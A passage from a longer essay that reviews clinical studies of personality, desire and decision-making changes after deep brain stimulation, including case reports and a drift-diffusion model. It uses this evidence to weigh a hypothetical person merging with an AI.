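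These results are good news for DBS, and the study's design makes them fairly convincing. The team recruited 52 of the 54 eligible patients they approached, so they didn't pick only people who were doing well. They asked about the traits before surgery, when patients couldn't know what they would lose. They also did not apply the usual correction for running many statistical tests, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a harmful change.

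The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of patients without surgery, so the improvement could have come from the stimulation, a change in medication, or hope about a new treatment. It doesn't seem to come simply from moving better, because patients whose movement improved most did not gain noticeably more on their chosen traits. But with a sample this small, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship between the two. It also covered only one hospital, where 92% of the patients were white.

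The study's most useful feature for assessing the stability assumption is that patients decided beforehand what would count as a loss. This comes close to asking whether the person before the operation would reject the person after it. But the method works best for changes that people think to worry about. Someone who feared losing their sense of humour might keep it but develop a gambling habit they hadn't thought to list. The study partly covers this gap by including a rating of how far the patient was still the same person overall.

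### What questionnaires and relatives add

Other studies have used standard personality questionnaires, often based on the "Big Five" traits. These are extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness (being trusting and cooperative), conscientiousness (being organised and self-disciplined), neuroticism (being anxious and emotionally unstable) and openness to new ideas and experiences.

A small Swedish study reported more negative results than the one from Cleveland. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 DBS patients, and one close relative of each, whether each of 44 characteristics in the patient had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment began. Twelve patients reported becoming less extraverted, 11 less conscientious and 11 more neurotic. Fourteen relatives reported more neuroticism in the patient,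 and 13 reported less extraversion. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while several relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable (seven according to the article's main text, four according to its abstract).

The study's scoring may make these changes look larger than they are. It counted a trait as changed if the answers for it added up to anything other than zero, so a patient rated as more anxious on one of the eight neuroticism questions and unchanged on the other seven would count as more neurotic. The totals show how many people noticed some change, but not how large it was. Respondents also had to compare the patient with the person they remembered from before treatment, typically four years earlier, and Parkinson's disease had been progressing throughout.

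The same study included 15 patients who had no electrodes in the brain and instead received levodopa through a pump into the gut. Ten of them reported becoming less conscientious, and 11 of their relatives reported that the patient had become more neurotic. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two treatments, so comparing them directly is risky, but changes like these can occur without DBS.

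*Personality Changes After Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Brezovar, Pažek and colleagues, 2022) also found disagreement between patients and relatives. The study included 27 patients in Slovenia and their caregivers. Both groups rated the patient's behaviour before and after surgery on seven-point scales, where higher scores meant more serious problems. They gave all the ratings an average of 11 months after the operation, so the "before" scores again relied on memory.

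Caregivers' average rating of patients' trouble with planning, persistence and judgement rose from 3.05 to 3.61, and their average rating of disturbed social behaviour rose from 2.52 to 2.99. These effects were fairly small, with effect sizes of about 0.3. Patients reported almost no change in themselves, with all effect sizes close to zero. The study left out eight patients because of complications, including two with severe agitation and one with depression after surgery, so it may have missed some of the largest changes.

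Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, avoided relying on memory by assessing 40 patients before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. At the second assessment, the patients scored lower on persistence, and their relatives reported that the patients acted with less forethought. The researchers interpreted this as a shift towards impulsivity.

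In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, Arten and Hamdan (2025) also avoided the problem of memory, but only because they tested everyone once. They compared 23 Parkinson's patients who had DBS and medication, 23 who had medication only, and 23 people without the disease. The two patient groups had similar scores on four of the Big Five traits and on tests of executive function, the skills people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold back automatic responses.

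The DBS group scored clearly lower on extraversion, averaging 23.0 points compared with 27.6 for the medication group, a gap of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. But the DBS patients had been ill for 17 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for the others, and had more symptoms of depression and apathy. We therefore can't tell from this study whether DBS made them less outgoing or whether they were already less outgoing before surgery. The two groups had similar scores on the other traits, but DBS may still have affected those traits, since a comparison between groups of 23 can reliably detect only large differences.

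*Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the quantitative and qualitative research and found very little evidence that broad personality traits change after DBS. Most studies of a given trait found no change or mixed results. For impulsivity, one study found no change, one found mixed results and one found an increase. The review found only one randomised trial that had measured personality, and most of the other studies were so small that they could have detected only the strongest effects.

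Wilt and colleagues also looked at a few studies that had asked patients about the goals they valued. These fairly consistently found that patients became better able to pursue work, leisure and social life. Interviews about how patients saw themselves had more mixed results, with some patients feeling closer to the person they used to be and others feeling estranged. The evidence for psychiatric patients is more limited, but *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, describes changes in personality or identity as typically mild and temporary, and not the norm.

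### What an average can hide

Most of these studies report group averages, which can stay the same while the people in the group change a lot. In this invented example, eight patients rate their patience out of ten before and after surgery:

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| After | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 |
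| Change | +3 | +3 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Six of the eight patients changed, and the families of G and H would find it absurd to say that DBS had no effect on patience. But a researcher who tested only the average would report no effect.

Brezovar and colleagues cite a study by Houeto and co-workers in which personality improved in eight patients, stayed the same in seven and got worse in eight. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016) report in *Deep Brain Stimulation: In Search of Reliable Instruments for Assessing Complex Personality-Related Changes* that 62.5% of the patients in that study also had moderate to severe problems with social adjustment. Another study by Houeto and co-workers found no change in personality traits, but it used a different questionnaire.

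Quality of life shows the same pattern in a much larger group. *Deep brain stimulation plus best medical therapy versus best medical therapy alone* reports that patients assigned to surgery in the PD SURG trial improved by an average of 5 points on a standard scale over a year. Individual changes ranged from an improvement of more than 30 points to a decline of more than 30.

Not all of this spread comes from treatment. People answer the same questionnaire differently on good and bad days, and over a year someone might retire or lose a friend. Some of the four Cleveland patients counted as losing a valued trait may just have marked the line in a slightly different place. A comparison group would also show how much individual scores change without DBS. If the scores of DBS patients spread out more than those of similar patients on medication, the treatment is probably changing people in different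 directions, even if both groups' averages stay the same.

For the stability assumption, the individual changes matter more than the average. Patient A's extra patience is of no use to patient H.

### Six possible causes

The stimulation current may act directly on circuits involved in emotion and self-control. Wilt and colleagues note that these circuits run so close to the movement circuit that current could spread to them. The clearest evidence that the current can affect thinking comes from verbal fluency, the ability to produce words quickly from a given category or starting letter. *Worsening of Verbal Fluency After Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Højlund, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which stimulation at 10 hertz improved fluency but worsened movement, while the usual 130 hertz did the reverse. Fluency isn't a personality trait, but the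 experiment shows that changing only the frequency can help one function and harm another.

**Electrode position.** If a lead is slightly off target or its current spreads too far, it may stimulate tissue the surgeon didn't mean to reach. Pugh and colleagues suggest testing for this by using segmented leads to steer the current away from that tissue. If the personality change disappears but the benefit for movement remains, the current was probably reaching the wrong tissue. If the change and the benefit increase and decrease together, stimulating the intended target is probably causing the change. This matters for merging because better engineering might prevent the first kind of change but not the second.

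**Surgery.** Pushing a lead into the brain damages a little tissue even if nobody ever turns on the current. Brezovar and colleagues cite a study that linked behavioural changes to the number of times surgeons had passed a fine recording electrode through the brain to find the target. That study's researchers suspected that tiny injuries were the main cause.

**Patients usually take less dopamine medication after subthalamic surgery.** The average cut was 53.5% in the Slovenian study. Dopamine drugs can make people more impulsive and reward-seeking, and cutting them has been linked to apathy, so a patient who becomes withdrawn after surgery may be reacting to the lower dose. Increased impulsivity is harder to explain this way, because a lower dose should normally reduce it. Medication also doesn't easily explain the lower extraversion that Arten and Hamdan found, because their DBS patients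 were taking about as much as the patients without DBS.

Parkinson's disease itself affects mood and behaviour. According to Wilt and colleagues, 30 to 40% of patients have depression or anxiety, and people with the disease tend to be cautious and less interested in novelty. In *Personality dimensions of patients can change during the course of Parkinson's disease*, Boussac, Arbus and colleagues (2021) studied patients who were still waiting for DBS. Scharfenort and colleagues' summary of that work reports that these patients' personalities already differed from those of other people their age, and that the stress of waiting for surgery might have contributed. A researcher who met such patients only after the operation could easily attribute traits they already had to the device.

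**Relief from illness.** Getting better can also change a person. Someone who has depended on a spouse for ten years may want to go out alone, and the spouse may see this as selfishness. Others find they have organised their whole life around an illness that now takes up little of their time. Neurosurgeons call this difficulty the "burden of normality". Any treatment that worked well enough could have the same effect.

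These causes can also combine. A lower dose of medication might make a patient apathetic only because the disease has already damaged the circuits the drugs were supporting.

### Which studies can separate them

Each kind of study rules out some of these causes and leaves others open.

| Comparison | Causes it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same patient with the current on and off, on the same medication | Surgery, medication, disease progression | Stimulation or relief from illness |
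| Current on soon after surgery or months later, decided at random | Surgery, disease progression | Stimulation, medication or relief |
| DBS or medication alone, decided at random | Disease progression | Everything that comes with DBS |
| Patients' ratings and relatives' ratings | None | All six causes, but shows whether the patient noticed |

On-off comparisons work best for effects that appear within minutes or hours. *A Review of Cognitive Outcomes Across Movement Disorder Patients* describes a comparison in which patients took a series of tests with the current off, then on, then off again. With the current on, they were faster at connecting numbers and letters in order but worse at learning which items went together.

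It is much harder to test whether a personality change reverses when the device is switched off, because personality questionnaires measure what someone is generally like. An hour without stimulation won't make a patient generally less sociable, though it may make them stiff and miserable enough to answer differently. To find out whether personality had changed back, researchers might have to leave the device off for weeks, and few patients with severe Parkinson's disease would agree to that.

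Delaying stimulation for some patients avoids this difficulty. *Neuropsychological outcomes from constant current deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Tröster, Jankovic and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which 136 patients had electrodes implanted on both sides of the brain. Researchers randomly assigned 101 to have the current switched on after a week and 35 to wait three months. Both groups had the same operation, so surgery alone could not explain any difference between them at three months.

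Fluency got worse in both groups, which suggests that the surgery caused some of the decline. Depression scores fell from 66.1 to 57.4 in the stimulated group but only from 69.3 to 66.2 in the group waiting for stimulation. The researchers concluded that the improvement depended on stimulation, not on placebo or surgery. But Højlund and colleagues describe the trial as open-label, so patients knew whether their device was on, and their expectations may have contributed to the improvement. The stimulated group had also reduced its medication more than the waiting group had.

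The trial measured apathy and disinhibition (difficulty holding back inappropriate behaviour), two of the changes people worry about most, but didn't use a full personality questionnaire. Apathy scores fell by 3.5 points with stimulation and by 3.2 without it. Disinhibition barely changed in either group. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that stimulation quickly changes personality, because the trial assigned patients to groups at random and the result doesn't rely on anyone's memory of what a patient used to be like. But the result is an average over three months, and with only 35 people in the waiting group, the trial could have missed a serious change in a few patients.

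Pugh and colleagues asked for a comparison group of people who improved just as much without DBS, but nobody has yet found one. The Swedish patients with pumps come fairly close, because they also had an advanced treatment for severe Parkinson's disease. A larger study could randomly assign similar patients to a pump or DBS, measure both groups before treatment, and compare those whose symptoms eased by the same amount. It would also have to track medication, because pump patients continue to get plenty of levodopa, while DBS patients usually take less than before.

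Relatives can't tell researchers what caused a personality change after DBS, but they may notice one that the patient misses. A man whose judgement has got worse may rely on that same judgement when he fills in a personality questionnaire, and conclude that nothing is wrong. His wife doesn't have this problem, but her ratings may be biased because she is exhausted or liked him better when he needed her.

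So it is reassuring that patients and partners in Cleveland broadly agreed about how the patients had changed, and worrying that those in Slovenia did not. The results may differ because the Cleveland patients chose traits that mattered to them and that they were probably used to noticing, while the Slovenian questionnaire covered faults such as poor judgement and insensitivity, which other people usually see first.

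### Stable traits and stable preferences

Overall, the evidence supports the stability assumption more than the older ethical literature suggests. After a year of continuous deep brain stimulation, most patients still see in themselves the traits they were afraid of losing. Anyone who argues against merging by claiming that DBS usually turns people into someone else is wrong about the evidence.

But a merger would have to be safe for the individual who goes through it, and the evidence for that is weaker. In Cleveland, 4 of the 49 patients, or about 8%, declined in something they had said they valued. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 20%. Many people with severe Parkinson's disease would accept that risk to be able to move. The risk would be much harder to justify for a healthy person who was merging to protect what they valued.

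Personality is also only a rough guide to what someone wants. A year after merging, the teacher with the elderly father might be as outgoing, conscientious and kind as before, and answer every Big Five question the same way, but no longer care about visiting him. None of these questionnaires would detect that change. Even the Cleveland study would detect it only if, before the operation, she had named her devotion to her father as one of the three things she most feared losing.

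## How can stimulation change what a person wants, and does the person notice?

Deep brain stimulation can change a person's mood, desires and tastes, sometimes within minutes. It can also lead people to make choices that go against what they want. Patients notice some of these changes and hear about others from a spouse or a doctor. Couples often disagree about whether a change is for the better.

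Such changes tend to be lost in group averages but show up in interviews. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine interview studies of 117 caregivers in total. One interviewee described a father who began to give hugs and compliments for the first time after surgery. He also bought an expensive watch, booked big holidays without discussing them with his wife, and wanted to write a book, but these changes passed after a short time.

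### Mood, desire and drive

The interviewee called this a manic phase. Hypomania is the milder form, in which someone is unusually cheerful, energetic and talkative, sleeps little, and takes risks they would normally avoid. Sremic and colleagues write that either can follow DBS, mostly soon after the operation, and is often temporary. Hypomania most often comes from stimulating the lower front part of the subthalamic nucleus, and clinicians can usually control it by changing the settings. Another relative in the caregiver review remembered a man who talked nonstop and rang people to say he would pick them up in ten minutes. The relative said the neurologist then "just changed channels or whatever, and that disappeared".

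Stimulation can also increase sexual desire. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a brain structure involved in reward. One woman, who had been content with sex once a fortnight, began to want it all the time. She hated this, and said it was as if someone standing next to her had the desire. She felt like herself again after her therapist found better settings. Other patients experienced a similar increase as a return to normal.

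Apathy is harder to explain. Sremic and colleagues report that it may increase after subthalamic stimulation, even though depression usually improves. One possible reason is that patients respond less to all emotional events, which would dull both distress and interest. Another is the cut in dopamine medication, in which case changing the stimulation might not help. But the trial that delayed stimulation for some patients found no average increase in apathy.

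Doctors diagnose an impulse control disorder when impulsive behaviour, such as gambling, compulsive shopping, binge eating or hypersexuality, seriously disrupts a person's life. These disorders affect up to about 25% of people who take medication for Parkinson's disease, according to *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024). The drugs are the main cause, and the behaviour mostly improves after DBS, although some patients develop it for the first time after surgery.

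That 25% is a rate for medication, not DBS. Sremic and colleagues point to a lack of data on psychological outcomes, so rates for the other changes are much less certain. These rates would also vary between clinics, because those that place leads accurately and correct the settings quickly will see fewer lasting problems.

### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

Most of these changes make a person want more or less of something, but one patient developed a specific preference that nobody had planned, for the music of Johnny Cash. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons in Amsterdam implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens on both sides. Within six months, helped by cognitive behavioural therapy, his score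 on the standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

Mr B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had kept to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and it moved him deeply. From then on he listened almost only to Johnny Cash, and bought all his CDs and DVDs. He walked up and down the room while the songs played, feeling like the hero of a film. Years later he still wasn't tired of them.

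Mantione and colleagues did not think this was a new compulsion, because he enjoyed listening, felt no anxiety beforehand, and was not distressed when something stopped him. They suggest that stimulation may have changed how his brain's reward system responded to rhythm and tone of voice. Or he may have liked the songs because they suited the confident man he had become, in which case any treatment that worked as well might have had a similar effect.

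Mantione and colleagues report that whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally went off, the patient ignored Johnny Cash and played his old favourites again, without noticing the change. This is the strongest evidence that stimulation directly affected his taste in music. Discover's *Brain Stimulation Makes Man A Johnny Cash Fan?* objected that the report was an anecdote, and no substitute for switching the device off without telling him.

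But *The 'Johnny Cash' compulsion*, an undated conference-style abstract by Mantione, reports that he went on listening only to Johnny Cash during the blinded phase of the trial, when the stimulation was off and he didn't know it. The 2014 article doesn't mention this.

The two accounts are hard to interpret. The blinded period may have been too short for his taste to change back. Or perhaps he had to realise that the device was off, for instance because his anxiety returned, before he stopped feeling like Mr B. II and went back to the old records. Stimulation may also have started the preference and habit then kept it going. The case is good evidence that a person's tastes can change sharply after stimulation begins. People often cite it to show that tastes change back when stimulation ends, but it is poor evidence for that.

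An unintended change can also be one most people would welcome. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a woman with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who stopped smoking and lost a lot of weight after stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, though it was unclear whether the stimulation directly caused these changes.

Mr B.'s new taste for Johnny Cash doesn't count against the stability assumption, because he was happy with it and would probably still have had the operation if someone had warned him. But nobody could have warned him, since his doctors were treating anxiety and compulsions and had no reason to expect that he would replace the music of his youth.

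### Choosing before thinking

People can also act differently because they decide too soon. The neuroscientist Michael Frank saw this in the first patient his team studied. The man presumably wanted to avoid falling as much as ever, but when he noticed something he wanted across the room, he set off without his wheelchair. CTV News reports that Frank had to catch him before he fell.

*Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007) showed that subthalamic stimulation interferes with people's normal tendency to slow down when options conflict. With the device on, patients decided faster when the choice was difficult. This effect was the same whether or not they had taken their dopamine medication.

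Suppose a friend invites the teacher with the elderly father to a concert on Sunday, when she normally visits him. If she thought about it long enough, she would choose the visit. But the reasons for each choice come to mind one at a time, and partly by chance. She might think first of her father waiting by the window, or of how long it has been since she went out.

The drift-diffusion model describes a decision like this as a running total that starts at zero. Considerations in favour of the visit push the total up, and considerations in favour of the concert push it down. On average it rises at a rate *v*, which is higher the more clearly she prefers the visit, but it also moves up and down at random. If it reaches *a*, she visits her father. If it falls to −*a* first, she goes to the concert. The threshold *a* is therefore the amount of evidence she needs before she commits herself. With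 the size of the random movement set to 1:

- error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*))
- mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

An error here means choosing the option she prefers less. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* increases. Times are in the model's own units, not seconds.

| | Rate *v* | Threshold *a* | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference, normal caution | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
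| Clear preference, threshold halved | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Weaker preference, normal caution | 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| Weaker preference, threshold doubled | 0.5 | 2 | 12% | 3.05 |

If she faced this choice on 50 Sundays a year, she would miss about 6 visits with normal caution and about 13 with the threshold halved, even though she prefers the visit just as strongly in both cases.

A weaker preference would also make her miss about 13 visits. Counting her visits would not show whether she had become hasty or cared less about her father, but timing her decisions would, because the hasty ones take about a quarter as long. This is also a problem for the direction assumption, because an AI system that learned what she wanted only from her choices might conclude that her father mattered less to her than before and start accepting invitations on her behalf.

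The last row of the table shows what people normally do when a choice is difficult. They raise the threshold, which slows the decision but limits mistakes. The subthalamic nucleus seems to help by delaying action while the rest of the brain weighs the options.

### What the experiments show

Recordings from patients' electrodes support this account. In *Neural Correlates of Decision Thresholds in the Human Subthalamic Nucleus*, Herz, Zavala and colleagues (2016) found that slow rhythmic activity in the nucleus before patients responded predicted how far they adjusted their threshold from one trial to the next. When patients were cautious, their threshold was higher on trials with more of this activity.

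Stimulating the nucleus tests whether it causes the adjustment. The review *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* cites work by Cavanagh and co-workers in which stimulation lowered the threshold and ended decisions prematurely. Herz, Frank and colleagues report the same effect across several studies, both when people judged what they saw and when they chose between options of different value.

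The extra mistakes also occur where the model predicts. In the Simon task, people might have to press the left button for a red light even when the light appears on the right, which means resisting an automatic urge to press the nearer button. In two of three studies that Herz, Frank and colleagues describe, stimulation increased errors among the fastest responses on these conflicting trials, but not among the slower ones. The third study found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

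With the device off, though, patients may be slow because they are stiff or shaking. *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation* avoids this problem by using short bursts of stimulation. Patients watched a cloud of moving dots and decided whether it was drifting left or right. The device switched on whenever a certain rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus grew strong enough, so the bursts came at different moments in different trials. In any tenth of a second, the device was on in roughly 43% of trials. The researchers could therefore compare decisions with and without stimulation at that moment, in the same session and with the patient in much the same condition.

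Bursts of stimulation made a difference only if they came between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds after the dots appeared. Patients raised their threshold when the dots were hard to read, unless they received a burst in that window.

In a later experiment, researchers asked patients to be either fast or accurate. Stimulation affected the speed of the decision and the speed of the hand movement at times several hundred milliseconds apart, and the sizes of the two effects were unrelated. This is good evidence that patients don't decide hastily just because they can move more easily. For hasty decisions, at least, researchers can separate the effect of the current from the effect of feeling better.

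Patients lose some of their ability to hold back when it would help, but they don't become hasty about everything. Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016), in *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, found that patients responded impulsively when they were under pressure to be quick. People's decision thresholds may also fall during a single decision, which stops them from dithering forever. Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, found that stimulation did not change this fall in a task with no conflict, time pressure or reward.

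Outside the laboratory, people can often correct a hasty choice. The teacher could call her friend back in the evening and cancel, but the man who left his wheelchair behind had no chance to correct his choice.

### Why gambling usually gets better

Gambling and compulsive shopping mostly improve after surgery, which seems odd if stimulation makes people hasty. Herz, Frank and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of impulsiveness. One is acting before thinking, and the other is giving too much weight to possible gains and too little to possible losses.

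Stimulation causes quicker decisions, and dopamine drugs cause the temptation to gamble. The drugs can also make people worse at learning from bad results, so that a losing hand at poker doesn't put them off. Patients who take less of the drugs after surgery are less tempted to gamble, though they may decide more quickly. Most studies have found no significant effect of stimulation on whether patients prefer a small reward now or a larger one later. This supports the stability assumption, because how much someone values the future is much closer to what we mean by a person's values than how fast they press a button.

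We can learn little about merging from the improvement in gambling, however, because it comes from the cut in medication. The medication is a less reassuring precedent than the electrodes, because it appears to change how attractive people find their options, and people on it can lose their savings doing what they then want to do.

### Mr B. and his wife

This matters more because people can't tell when it is happening to them. They don't notice the loss of a tenth of a second of hesitation, so a hasty decision feels like any other.

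Larger changes can escape notice too. Mr B. was also one of the 18 patients de Haan and colleagues interviewed, and they call him Adrian. A few minutes into one session of stimulation, someone asked whether he had noticed that he was completely different. He hadn't, but he agreed as soon as he thought about it.

He was delighted with the result. He estimated that about 95% of his compulsions had gone, and he enjoyed going to birthday parties and dinners with his wife. He believed he had become the man he would have been if he had not fallen ill at 13, and he saw his father's mannerisms in himself.

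His wife was glad he suffered less, but felt that "This is not the man I married". She said he talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he was annoying people. With friends, he talked at length about the latest research on DBS and hardly asked about their lives. She was often embarrassed and less keen to go out with him. They tried other stimulation settings, but the compulsions came straight back.

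It is hard to say who was right. If he had become worse at noticing other people's reactions, he would also be less likely to notice the change. But he was already ill when his wife married him, so she had never known him as an adult without the disorder. Both may have been describing him accurately while disagreeing about which version was really him and whether stimulation was worth its drawbacks.

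### Feeling more like oneself

In all, 13 of the 18 patients in the study thought they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged as people, and one felt less like herself overall. The researchers chose patients to get a wide range of experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended people who could express themselves well, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common each experience is. But the study does show that a person can change a great deal and still feel the change is their own.

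Relatives sometimes agree with patients about how stimulation has changed them. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews in which patients and carers both said that patients felt more themselves and were better able to act on their own wishes. The researchers consider the term "personality change" misleading for these patients, because the illness had kept them from developing as people.

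De Haan and colleagues also conclude that their patients mostly changed how they acted, while their values and outlook stayed the same. For example, people who had always been annoyed by something now said so. This explanation is plausible for many of the interviews and, if true, would be encouraging for anyone considering merging with AI.

It doesn't fit all of them, though. A woman they call Janet used to help everyone around her, but now tended to wait and see whether somebody else would. She had once cared more about keeping a friendship than about how a remark made her feel. Now she spoke her mind, and if she ended up with no friends, there was nothing she could do about it. She had already lost several. She had also stopped reading and felt less creative in her painting.

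Janet's preferences had changed, in that she ranked things differently. She didn't like some of the changes, and wondered whether her late mother would have recognised her. Yet she thought this was probably who she was, and that the disorder had made her adjust too much to other people. She saw the change as her own but didn't fully endorse it, meaning that she didn't fully approve of it on reflection.

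Something like this could easily happen to the teacher. A year after merging with an AI, she might stop visiting her father and say that guilt was the only reason she ever went. She might be right, but she would give the same explanation if the connection had simply made her care less.

### When patients do not mind

Some changes make people less inclined to examine themselves. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, based on interviews with 18 patients, reports more confidence and trust, but also more impulsiveness, less reflection and a more careless attitude. For people who had spent decades checking and worrying, caring and reflecting less could be a large part of the cure. One patient quoted in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* summed up the effect as "What do I care?" When the device came on, the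 patient felt happier and less anxious, but also rather indifferent.

De Haan and colleagues point out that patients who have become more careless may not worry about having changed, even when their partners do. They compare these patients to drunk people, who rarely see their condition as a problem.

The reverse also happens. The woman who felt less like herself overall had noticed that she was short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once. She wondered whether this was just her personality, and she was sure it wasn't only after a therapist who had known her since she was 15 told her so.

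### What spouses see

Families of people with Parkinson's disease report many of the same disagreements. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) assessed 29 patients before subthalamic surgery and again 18 to 24 months afterward. The patients moved much better, their thinking had not changed significantly, and their quality of life had improved, but their social adjustment had not improved. Marital conflicts occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to work.

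These numbers don't show that stimulation changed what patients wanted. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the couples would have quarrelled anyway. Cavallieri and colleagues rate the study's quality as low. The seven people who didn't return to work may have been unable to, or may have preferred to spend a few good years on other things.

One wife's complaint shows how hard it is to interpret such conflicts, since her husband may have become selfish or may have got his life back. She said they had been a perfect couple while he was ill, but now he wanted to go out and meet people like a young man. "I would rather he be like he was before", she said, describing his earlier self as nice and docile.

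In a 2020 study that Cavallieri and colleagues summarise, Thomson and co-workers interviewed 11 patients and a caregiver for each, before surgery and nine months after it. Some patients seemed to return to who they had been before the illness. Others changed in ways that were hard on their caregivers, especially when the disease was getting worse. Neither patients nor caregivers seemed to know much about the risk of personality change.

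Another study in the same review, by Mosley and co-workers (2019), focused on ten couples in which stimulation had caused psychiatric symptoms. Many spouses saw the person's "real" or "younger" self coming out. But those who had watched the patient's mental state change with the settings tended to see the behaviour as inauthentic and beyond the patient's control. One spouse said that a small change in voltage was enough to produce a different person, but that the bad behaviour was still bad.

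This suggests that people judge where a change comes from largely by its timing. If a man becomes reckless an hour after a clinic visit, his wife suspects the device, but she might put the same change down to age if it took two years. If a merged AI adapted to its owner a little every day, nobody would have an obvious before and after to compare.

Patients sometimes know what they are doing and disagree with others only about whether it is a problem. A woman whose husband gambled by telephone told interviewers that he considered the gambling his own business, but she thought an empty bank account would be her business too. Asking him whether he had noticed a change would not have helped much.

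### Checking one's own values

A healthy person who merged with an AI would have an advantage over these patients, because she would know what she was like beforehand. Nine of de Haan and colleagues' interviewees tried to work out which changes were really theirs by comparing themselves with the person they had been before the illness, which is nearly impossible for someone who fell ill as a child. The teacher could write down what mattered to her before the merger, as the Cleveland patients did with the traits they most feared losing, and look at the list every few months.

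She could see from the list that something had changed, but not whether she should mind. If she read that she had wanted to spend more time with her father, and she no longer wanted to, she would have to use her new values to decide whether her old self had been right.

The patients' experience also suggests which changes a person merged with an AI would notice. The woman with the unwanted sexual desire noticed it immediately because it felt like someone else's, while Mr B. had to be told about his change. People seem to notice a new desire more easily when it feels foreign than when it feels like their own. But supporters of merging want the AI's contributions to feel like the person's own thoughts, and a connection that achieved this would remove the foreign feeling that made the woman call her therapist.

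The teacher could try to make up for this by being suspicious of everything, but she could then end up doubting the affection for her father that she still had. In *Losing Meaning* (2021), Leuenberger argues that feelings can lose their personal meaning when people explain them by what a device or drug does to the brain. Someone who learns that one of their traits came from brain chemistry may start to wonder whether their love for their husband did too.

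The teacher's best protection is probably other people. A single question made Mr B. see that he had changed, and a therapist's memory settled the other woman's doubts. But these observers were useful because nobody was stimulating their brains. If the teacher's friends and doctors had all merged with the same kind of AI, and it had changed them in the same direction, they might not notice anything odd about her.

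## When a stimulated person chooses, whose preferences count?

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease who had to choose between a clear mind and physical mobility. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his normal mood and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed.

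The doctors found no setting between these two states. Without stimulation, he would live in a nursing home, severely disabled but in his right mind. With it, he would live in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. They asked him to decide with the stimulation off, because he had decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice) only then. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, where he was legally committed.

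Few patients face a choice this stark. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that about 4% of people develop hypomania after subthalamic stimulation, and clinicians can usually control it. But the Dutch case raises a problem that could arise with any device that affects judgement. A person's answer may depend on how the device is set when they are asked.

The doctors had a good reason to ask the man while he was lucid, since mania had taken away his ability to weigh the options. *No going back?* adds that he could decide for himself only because the mania was reversible. His choice is still open to dispute. He used his good judgement to choose a state in which he could no longer assess that decision. He was also confined to bed when he chose, which could make almost any alternative look attractive. And he had no say while manic, though that was the state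 in which he would have to live on the ward.

### What makes a preference one's own?

One simple answer is to count whatever a person wants now, but then whoever controls the stimulator's settings also controls which preferences count. The lucid man wanted to move, so the doctors should switch the current on. Once it is on, he wants to spend money he doesn't have, and that desire counts just as much, so nobody could say that the debts went against his wishes. This answer gives us no way to choose between the two states.

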